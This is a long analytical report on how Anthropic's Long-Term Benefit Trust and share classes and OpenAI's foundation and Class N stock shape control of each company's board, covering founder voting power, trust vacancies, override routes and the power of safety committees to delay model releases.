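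The tie-break would not have applied to a vote on his own dismissal. But dismissal takes a majority, so he would have stayed if he cast his ordinary vote and the board split three to three. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have removed him by four votes to three. The trustees could have elected someone to that seat at any time. Their three directors could also have filled it under Delaware's default rule, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws provided otherwise.

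### How the trustees used their right

The trust was slow to use its power from the start. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce one until May 2024, when it named Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops infers that it was the trust, since the other stockholders' seats were full. Later that year the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to *Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*.

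From November 2024, the trust had the right to elect three of five directors, but for the next 15 months it had elected no more than two. The 2024 charter left only two seats to other stockholders, yet three directors whom the trust had not chosen were serving, so one of them apparently held a seat that the trust could have filled. The trust's directors cannot have outnumbered the rest for more than about three months before October 2026, because they needed both Liddell and Narasimhan to do so, and Kreps left in May.

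The trust itself has also rarely been at full strength. Its founding members were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, who runs the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

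Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and nobody replaced either of them for more than a year. In June 2025, Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, bringing the number of trustees to four. In January 2026, Bahl and Robinson finished their terms and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July.

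Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs's appointment in October brought the trust back to four members, of whom only Shah was a founding trustee. Going by the announced dates, the trust has not had five members since December 2023.

Cuéllar's move is relevant to the trust's independence. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time. These rules cover a trustee's financial interests while in office, but not the prospect of a senior job at the company afterwards, which could make a trustee reluctant to antagonise its management. There is no sign that this prospect influenced Cuéllar, who served for about seven months, but nothing in the published rules prevents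 Anthropic from recruiting another trustee directly, as it did him.

### Is the trust powerless?

In 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Lab Watch that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the threat of this might deter the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. He thought Anthropic could easily publish the voting percentages, so he suspected that the company was withholding them because they would look bad.

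The charter turned out to require high percentages, which counts against that suspicion. The Anthropic employee who defended the trust argued that its right to elect a majority could not change without the trustees' approval, short of some "extremely difficult amendments", and was right as far as the charter goes. But the threat Stein-Perlman described could still have come from the trust agreement, which he could not check. He had also allowed that some outside power over the trust might be desirable in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, so he objected more to the lack of disclosure than to having a failsafe.

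Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, pointed to a clause in earlier versions of the charter. Under it, decisions listed in an unpublished investors' agreement needed approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the serving directors. The trust's majority of three directors out of five, or 60%, would have fallen just short. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, Samin argued, the trust's directors could not have done so alone. Nobody outside the company has shown that the list included this. According to loops, the September 2026 charter no longer contained the clause, but the investors' agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

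Anthropic's reassurances to investors encouraged such doubts. After the crisis at OpenAI, a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had elected three of the five directors. This was true of the trustees, but the three directors they elected would have that power. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see a similar crisis happening at Anthropic. One critic in the online debate argued that such reassurances are themselves harmful, because the power of a body like the trust depends partly on whether people believe it has any.

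People also disagree about what directors will do once the trust has elected them. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* judged the trust's influence limited because the directors it elects would face much the same incentives as the others. The Anthropic employee replied that this confuses incentives with duties. All directors owe the same duties, but one chosen by the trust is likely to have a very different financial stake from the chief executive's. The reply is sound, but it omits that only the trust can decline to re-elect its directors. How much this matters depends on whether the trustees would use that power against a director who was too lenient, and they have not done so publicly.

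The critics' most persistent complaint is about whom the trust has chosen. Samin found no evidence that Hastings cared much about catastrophic risks from AI. Others objected that the directors and trustees serve part-time, and that neither the board nor the trust has included an outside AI safety specialist since Christiano left. In late 2026, thezvi similarly described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The employee answered that critics without board experience misjudge how boards normally work, and that the trust is a backstop for the mission, not a second management team. One critic agreed that the trust behaved as such bodies normally do, but thought normal standards were far too low for a company building technology this dangerous.

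The appointments are consistent with either view. Experienced executives may be the people who could run Anthropic through a crisis and keep its staff, which OpenAI's directors could not do in 2023, but they may also be the least inclined to start a crisis over a safety concern. No public disagreement between the trust's directors and Anthropic's management has yet shown which view is right.

The employee defended the empty seats by saying that the trust never had a deadline and that a few months' search for the right person is reasonable. Another participant suggested that such a body might keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency while it waited for a better candidate. The employee's defence was stronger while the trust's majority was still being phased in. By October 2026 the fourth seat had been empty for over four months, and until the trust filled it, the other directors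 could outvote the trust's directors whenever the chief executive broke a tie.

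## Anthropic's charter as a listed company

When Anthropic went public, its seven founders gained a majority of the votes that elect three of the company's seven directors. The trust still elects the other four, but it now needs the founders' agreement to fill one of those seats, so in practice each side controls three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this structure. The company filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

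### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sells only Class A to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describe what each class does:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters, including the election of three directors | Yes |
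| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on the same matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, and generally has no other vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of special matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

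Under the September charter, common stockholders elected two directors and holders of voting preferred stock elected a third. Class A and Class F now elect all three together. Founder LLC has most of those votes, so the founders can fill the one seat that the early investors used to elect on their own.

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which do not vote on ordinary matters. According to thezvi, the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are also Class N. When one of these holders sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain that class's voting rights. A large sale by Google or Amazon could therefore add many votes to the Class A total, which is one reason the founders would not want a share with a fixed number of votes.

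### How seven founders direct half the vote

According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that worked from the final prospectus, the charter sets the weight of the Class F share on the date chosen for each stockholder vote, so that the share always makes up 50.1% of the votes available on general matters. If the Class A shares together carry A votes, the Class F share carries A × 50.1 ÷ 49.9.

If there are 1,000 million Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004 million. If Anthropic then issues another 250 million Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 1,255 million and the founders keep their 50.1%. With a fixed 1,004 million votes, they would fall to 44.5% and lose their majority.

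The founders could not have kept control through their own holdings. A person close to the company put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders hold a total of about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, based on figures in Financial Express. Each founder can vote these shares independently of Founder LLC. If the shares made up a tenth of the Class A vote, the founders' combined share of the total vote would be about 55%.

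Within Founder LLC, each founder has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can therefore decide an ordinary stockholder vote. Even if the other three sided with every public investor, they would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. The Amodei siblings need only two other founders to vote with them. Libnanews reports that some decisions require more than a simple majority of the founders.

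Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when the founders fail to reach a majority among themselves, for example because one has left and the other six split evenly. If enough Class A holders vote, the Class F votes then generally divide in the same proportions as theirs. If Class A holders favour a candidate by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so the Class A holders in effect decide the election. A serious quarrel among the founders could therefore let public investors fill three board seats.

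### What the founders could do to the trust

The founders now have 50.1% of the ordinary vote and the power to fill three seats, like the hostile investors in the earlier example of a seven-seat board. This protects the trust well against outsiders, because no group of investors can assemble an ordinary majority and a hostile bidder would have to win over four founders. But the founders themselves could now try the indirect attacks described in that example.

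Enlarging the board probably would not help the founders. NDTV Profit and Libnanews describe the trust's directors as a majority of the board's authorised seats. If the charter defines the trust's right to elect directors that way, and the founders used a bylaw to raise the board from seven seats to nine, the trust would go from four seats to five.

A merger is a more serious danger. The Class T share generally votes only on directors, and Founder LLC alone can supply the stockholder majority that Delaware requires to approve a merger or end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Unless the charter gives the trust a separate vote on these steps, the trust relies on the board, which must approve them first. The founders' three directors would need one more vote, most likely from the director whose seat the two sides share.

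### The condition on the trust's fourth seat

The trust elects three directors directly. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, it also nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. thezvi also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for this exception.

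Like a presiding arbitrator, the fourth director must be acceptable to both sides, in this case the trust and the committee. The trust can refuse to nominate a friend of the founders, and the committee can refuse anyone it considers too hostile to them. The committee would probably reject a candidate who has publicly said that Anthropic should stop training larger models. If the trustees take their task seriously, they would probably not nominate an executive who has never shown any interest in safety.

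Disagreement between the trustees and the committee favours the sitting director. Suppose the fourth director begins to side with the founders and the trustees want a replacement. They cannot remove the director unless the committee agrees. If they wait for the term to end and the committee rejects their new nominee, the sitting director stays on by default. The first choice for the seat therefore matters more than later ones. The trust had left its fourth seat empty as recently as October.

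An empty seat would leave the board split three to three. If Anthropic kept the September charter's tie-break, which favours the chief executive, the nominating committee could give the founders' side control of most board decisions by rejecting the trust's nominees. Without the tie-break, neither side could pass anything the other opposed, so the chief executive would keep the job and existing plans would go ahead.

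Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with management would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority". He is right about removal, but the trustees have more power than he suggests, because their three directors can still block any board decision that needs four votes. They can use this power to stop a merger or a charter amendment if the fourth director agrees with them or abstains, but not to dismiss a chief executive or order a halt to a model's release.

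### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations to the board. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. Such a company also does not need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust can elect a majority of its directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. Oddly, the trust's power over the board is the legal reason a founder may sit on the committee that can reject the trust's choice for the fourth seat. If neither the trust nor anyone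 else controlled the election of directors, Nasdaq would expect independent directors to decide whether to reject that choice.

The trust may be able to get the committee's members replaced. Under Delaware's default rules, a board appoints its own committees, so four directors could vote to change the membership. But the trust's three reliable directors would need the fourth director's support, and Anthropic may have fixed the committee's membership in its charter or in a contract.

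The directors chosen by the trust also hold other important posts. Anthropic has created a board committee on safety and risk, whose members, according to Reuters, are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. These posts should let the three learn early about a dangerous model and formally object to its release. Whether they could stop the release would still depend on the committee's powers and on a fourth vote in the full board.

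### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

One of thezvi's main conclusions from the filing is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The summary gives no voting threshold. The Associated Press attributes the limits on the trust to the condition on its fourth seat and does not mention an override. Libnanews notes only that the Class T terms have their own conditions for amendment.

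thezvi's reading is plausible for two other reasons. Anthropic had no obvious reason to give up its 2023 stockholder failsafe before a listing, and the reading would explain why Class E exists. Class E holders vote on very little, and their shares disappear at the same time as the founders' share, which suggests that Anthropic designed the two classes to work together.

According to thezvi, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged 100,000 shares thus has about ten times as many votes as someone who has pledged 10,000, and an employee who has pledged nothing has little or no say. The rule is probably meant to give the votes to people who will personally gain least from a higher share price. It also favours those who joined early and received a lot of stock over recent recruits, regardless of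 how much the recruits know about safety.

How easy an override would be depends on how Anthropic counts the votes. Suppose each group must approve separately, by a simple majority, and thirty early employees pledged 55 million of the 100 million shares that employees have pledged. Those thirty and four of the seven founders could then overrule the trust, which is 34 people at a company with about 5,300 employees. If the founders' approval required five of their seven votes, three founders could block the override, and if it required six, two could.

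The arithmetic is different if Anthropic counts all the votes together and requires a supermajority. Assume that the Class F share keeps its 50.1% in such a vote:

| Required majority | Further votes the founders need | As a share of all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 16.6% | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9% | 70% |

The 2024 charter used the 75% and 85% levels for changes to the trust's rights. At either level, founders and employees could succeed on their own only if Class E carried at least half of the votes outside Founder LLC. Otherwise they would need votes from Class A shares, some of which the founders hold. Separate approvals therefore fit thezvi's description better, because each group could refuse without needing anyone else's vote.

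### Whether the trustees would have to consent

The trust has a class vote under Delaware law, so the trustees probably have a veto. If the founders and employees can still override them, Anthropic must have provided a way to do so without an ordinary charter amendment.

The terms of the Class T share could provide an override by making the share convert or lose its rights after a specified vote. Anthropic did something similar with Class F and Class E, which it will redeem for nothing when the founders' control ends. But if the September charter's bar on converting the Class T share without the trust's consent remained in force after the listing, the override is more likely to be in the trust agreement, as a power to replace or instruct the trustees. The trustees would have accepted that power when they took office, so nobody would need their consent later.

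A vote to replace the trustees would keep the trust's board seats and change only who fills them, and the new trustees would still have to serve the trust's purpose. Cancelling the Class T share would instead give those seats to the ordinary stockholders, unless the charter reserved them for somebody else. If the ordinary stockholders did get the seats, Founder LLC would elect the entire board. The founders would therefore be voting on whether to increase their own power, and only the employees could check them.

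There is a good argument for some override. Trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate, so without one, trustees who had lost their judgment or come under the influence of a government or a rival could keep control of the board indefinitely. Founders and employees know the company's work better than public investors do, and many joined because of its mission. An override that public investors could use alone would be much more dangerous to that mission.

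Employees may still be a weak check on the people who run their company. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the directors, and Anthropic's executives also have power over the careers of those who hold Class E shares. The comparison is imperfect, because many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares for their own benefit, whereas Class E votes are tied to shares that their owners have promised to give away. But donors may still want to give as much as possible, so an employee who has promised $50 million of stock to malaria prevention has a legitimate reason to dislike a board that shelves a profitable model.

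### If the Class T share disappears or changes hands

Anthropic's filing allows for the Class T stock to cease to exist or to be held by someone not bound by the company's mission. The company told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The trust cannot sell its share, according to the Associated Press, so a change of holder would presumably come through an amendment or legal event.

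Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions under a new holder, according to Reuters. This is a modest safeguard, because the duty to balance leaves directors wide discretion. A new holder could choose four people who sincerely believed that selling powerful models quickly was the best way to help humanity. They could comply with the charter and make very different decisions from directors chosen by the present trustees. The trustees have their own duty to serve the trust's purpose when they choose directors, and that additional protection would be lost.

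### When the founders leave

The founders' control ends in stages. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for no payment. This would require five of the seven founders to leave, and the founders' control would last about another 18 months after that. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end their control.

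The arrangement could concentrate power much more in its last years than in its first. If only three of the seven founders remained and the same voting rule still applied, a majority would be two people instead of four, and those two could direct 50.1% of the ordinary vote for as long as the third stayed. During the transition period, one or two people could control the Class F share unless Founder LLC's rules provide otherwise.

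After the redemption, Class A holders alone elect the three ordinary directors and decide general matters. The trust keeps its right to elect the Class T directors if the Class T share still exists. The override that thezvi describes would have to lapse or pass to other stockholders, because both classes that used it would be gone. No other body would then have power over the board comparable to the trust's. But the trustees would still act only through directors, so thezvi overstates their role in expecting the trust to run Anthropic.

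The board also becomes staggered at that point. Its members divide into three groups of similar size (two, two and three for a board of seven), and one group is elected each year for a three-year term. While the trust elects a majority, this adds little protection against a takeover, because a buyer of every Class A share could win only the three ordinary seats. Staggering would matter much more if the trust had lost that majority. A hostile buyer would then need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats, giving the company a year or more to find a defence.

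Staggered terms could also make it harder for the trust to replace its own directors. By default, the trustees could then remove a director only for cause, and being cautious or ineffective is usually not cause. The charter can override this default for the Class T seats. Otherwise, the trustees might have to wait up to three years for a director's term to end. Anthropic says the trust has authority to remove directors as well as elect them, so the drafters probably dealt with the problem.

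This may come too late to affect the most important decisions. thezvi expects the founders' control to last well past the time when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. In 2023, Anthropic argued that a company needs more checks as it matures. But when it went public as a far larger company, it strengthened the founders' position and accepted a limit on the trust's power.

### The company's case and its critics

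Anthropic's case rests mainly on the founders' character and record. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal interest in a high share price. Anthropic added that the trustees' financial independence lets them judge whether the company is balancing its duties properly.

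Gadinis's example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter supports the design. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. At Anthropic, a bidder who wanted a merger would also need the votes of Founder LLC, which has no economic interest in the price because the Class F share pays nothing. The founders would still gain a lot from their own Class A shares, less whatever they give away.

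The stewardship argument is weaker over the long term. Unless Founder LLC's rules impose a duty like the directors' or the trustees', the founders can vote the Class F share however they like. The design protects the mission as long as at least four of them remain committed to it, but it would equally protect their decisions if they changed their minds.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's structure with those of founder-controlled technology companies and the New York Times, where a family trust controls the class of stock that elects most of the directors. Reuters noted that Anthropic spreads power among seven people, while SpaceX's recent listing concentrated it in Musk. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent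 among public companies. Founders and family owners elsewhere usually have a large financial stake in the company they control, but neither the Class F nor the Class T share gives its holder any claim on Anthropic's profits.

Anthropic warned investors that its governance structure could obstruct a merger, a takeover bid or an attempt to remove directors, and that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. It also warned that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Including the long term is unusual, because companies often defend principles that reduce their profits by arguing that they will be profitable eventually. thezvi nonetheless thought the filing as a whole played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for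 safety.

Before the filing, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argued in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from investors who want profits and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. They consider the resulting conflict potentially unmanageable. The listing has added to the number of such people at Anthropic by giving the founders a guaranteed vote that does not depend on what they own. But it has also reduced the risk that the trustees will impose large sacrifices of profit over the founders' objections. The condition on the fourth seat may therefore reassure an investor who worries about the trust, for the same reason that it would worry someone who relies on the trust for safety.

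Other observers focus on whether anyone would use these powers when doing so was expensive. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and studies unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit in an interview for Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed a practical test for investors: whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. On Anthropic's board, a pause that the founders opposed would need support from the trust's three directors and the fourth director whom both sides had accepted.

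Public ownership may make such a conflict easier to see. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions, and expects Anthropic to answer more of them than securities law requires because it wants their trust.

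## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that appoints the whole board, backed by two attorneys general

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can fill every seat on the company's board without anyone's consent, whereas Anthropic's trust needs a company committee's consent to fill one of its four board seats. The nonprofit has held this right under a new structure since October 2025, when it also made written commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors would find it very hard to take the right away. The weak point is that nine of the nonprofit's eleven board members also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise.

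OpenAI's original plan, proposed in December 2024, was for a PBC to run the business by itself while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024, and she worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after talks with both states.

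The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC ("the Group"). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

### The Class N stock

Only the foundation holds Class N stock. As long as it keeps this stock, it alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Selling new ordinary shares doesn't weaken this power, and nobody can outnumber the foundation's directors by adding seats, because the foundation would fill those too.

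Class N also carries six vetoes, which the California Attorney General (2025) quoted from the Group's charter in a memorandum of understanding with the foundation. The Group needs the foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend Article III of the charter, which states the mission
- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in most charters covers mergers and sales that change who controls the company
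- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B common stock
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise"

The wording about mergers matters because Delaware's default class vote covers charter amendments but not mergers. Under it, even investors who held every ordinary share would need the foundation's agreement to merge the Group into a shell company with a different charter.

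The veto on new Class N stock prevents the Group from giving anyone else the same powers. There may also be no more Class N shares to issue. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the charter authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The single share above the round number is probably the only Class N share.

The exception for Class B is harder to interpret. The Group can issue Class B shares in acquisitions, and authorise more of them, without the foundation's approval. The foundation has the sole right to appoint directors, but the exception would be unnecessary if Class B could never vote on them. Perhaps Class B holders would elect the board if the foundation ever gave up its Class N stock.

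California's memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the stock and sets no conditions on that decision. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust if they act together. OpenAI's investors and staff have no known equivalent power, so the main legal threat to the foundation's control is a decision by the foundation itself to give up the stock.

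### The investors' power to remove directors

Investors cannot appoint directors, but they can remove some. Under the charter, stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee that opposed the original plan. The statement adds that stockholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's default rule, only the class that elects a director can remove that director without cause, so the charter gives investors more power than they would otherwise have. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's power to remove directors as "sole", but both attorneys general used that word only for its power to appoint them.

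The Group has nine directors, so investors could remove three in a year. They could not take over the board this way, because the foundation would choose all three successors and could reappoint the same people unless the charter forbids it. But investors could still remove a director who had held up a profitable product, and that possibility may make some directors more reluctant to displease them.

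Investors would find it hard to win a removal vote. If every share counts equally and the foundation votes its 26% against removal, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares. If Microsoft also voted its 27% against, the removal would fail. The foundation's protection weakens as the Group issues more shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that a funding round in March 2026 could have reduced the foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the share investors need from the other holders to about 86%. If the stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%.

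### Charter terms and promises to the states

OpenAI's commitments have different legal bases. Some are in the Group's charter, two depend on contracts between the foundation and the Group, and others appear only in the documents the two attorneys general obtained. California's document is an agreement with the foundation. Delaware's is a Statement of No Objection, which Jennings issued on condition that OpenAI make largely the same commitments (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

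| Term | Where it appears | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints all the Group's directors | Charter and both states' documents | While the foundation holds Class N | The foundation and the attorneys general |
| The foundation's six vetoes | Charter and both states' documents | While the foundation holds Class N | The foundation and the attorneys general |
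| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Charter and both states' documents | Until a charter amendment that the foundation approves | The foundation, as a stockholder, and the attorneys general |
| The safety committee's right of approval | An unpublished contract and both states' documents | No end date in California's memorandum | The foundation and the attorneys general |
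| The Group gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | An unpublished contract and both states' documents | Until the foundation agrees in writing to end the contract | The foundation and the attorneys general |
| Two directors sit only on the foundation's board | Both states' documents | No end date in California's memorandum | The attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | Both states' documents | No end date in California's memorandum | The attorneys general |

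California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco hears any dispute. Because the Group is not a party to the agreement, California would normally pursue the foundation for failing to prevent the Group from breaking a promise. Investors, employees and campaigners are not parties either, so they probably cannot sue under the memorandum.

Suppose the Group's bankers want investors to elect two directors before a stock market listing. The Group's board proposes a charter amendment to allow this, which needs the foundation's written approval. The foundation must send California's attorney general a notice containing all the material facts at least 21 days before approving the amendment. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. Delaware's terms provide for the same period.

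Neither attorney general can veto the amendment. To stop the foundation from going ahead after 21 days, one of them would have to persuade a court. The memorandum allows for such amendments, so approving one after proper notice would not obviously violate it. The attorney general would probably have to argue that the foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the mission, and judges usually give directors wide discretion.

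The notice rule may also have a gap, because it covers amendments that reduce the rights of Class N stock but does not specifically mention the foundation giving up the stock. The foundation would presumably have to give notice anyway, since the rule also covers a change of control.

State enforcement still does a lot to protect OpenAI's mission. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general could in principle act if the foundation's directors appointed people who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Jennings said publicly that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Anthropic's trust has no known enforcer with a comparable duty to the public. But an attorney general has many other cases, and a successor could agree to end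 the memorandum.

### The mission-only rule

In an ordinary PBC, directors balance the mission against stockholders' profits. But when the Group's directors decide "safety and security issues", its charter requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity.

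Suppose a three-month delay to a model would cost $2 billion in sales but give engineers time to fix a weakness that criminals could exploit. A director of an ordinary PBC could decide that the extra safety was not worth the loss. A director of the Group is not allowed to count the $2 billion as a loss to stockholders. An investor would also find it hard to sue over the delay, because the charter forbids the directors to consider the investor's complaint.

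Directors can still consider money indirectly. A director could argue, perhaps sincerely and sometimes correctly, that losing $2 billion would harm humanity by letting a less careful rival take the lead. In 2023, Sutskever similarly judged that the mission would suffer if the company collapsed. The rule changes which reasons directors may give, but it may not change the decisions of those who believe OpenAI's commercial success is good for humanity, so it still matters who is chosen as a director.

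The rule's scope is also unclear. It covers everything the foundation's safety committee does, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticized the rule in 2025 for not expressly covering areas such as lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

The foundation can enforce the rule more easily than Anthropic's trust could enforce a similar one. It owns far more than the 2% of shares a stockholder needs to sue a private PBC over its balancing duty. The rule is also in Article III of the charter, so the Group cannot delete it without the foundation's approval.

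### A committee that can stop a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the Group develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. As part of the restructuring, the foundation and the Group agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. Neither the resolution nor the contract is public, although the foundation must give the contract to California's attorney general.

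The committee has used its power. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more information had caused many other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than exists for Anthropic's trust, whose directors have never publicly opposed the company's management. But Kolter's account does not show how long the delays were or what they cost, so it is hard to know how the Group would react to a halt that threatened a year's revenue.

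The committee belongs to the foundation, so its power depends on who controls the foundation's board. If the committee halts a model and most of the Group's directors disagree, they cannot overrule it as directors of the Group. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, and as foundation directors they could vote to change the committee's members. They could also narrow its powers, after notifying California of any material change.

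The nine still could not make one of themselves the committee's chair unless that person left the Group's board, because the chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on it. They would also owe their duty to the mission when they voted, and an attorney general could sue if they replaced the committee to protect profits. But California's memorandum does not require them to give notice when they change the committee's other members, so the attorney general might learn of a change only afterwards.

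Under the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, the foundation's directors elected one another, and California's memorandum doesn't change this. If the foundation still uses this system, the nine directors who also sit on the Group's board have enough votes to decide who joins and leaves the foundation's board.

### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, the foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and its safety committee. Christiano attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

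The table lists the eleven directors after Christiano's appointment, with the business ties that Not For Private Gain identified in its report that month:

| Foundation director | Votes on the Group's board | Business tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of the Group | Yes | Has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
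| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None named |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None named |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None named |
| Zico Kolter | No | None named |
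| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after the report |

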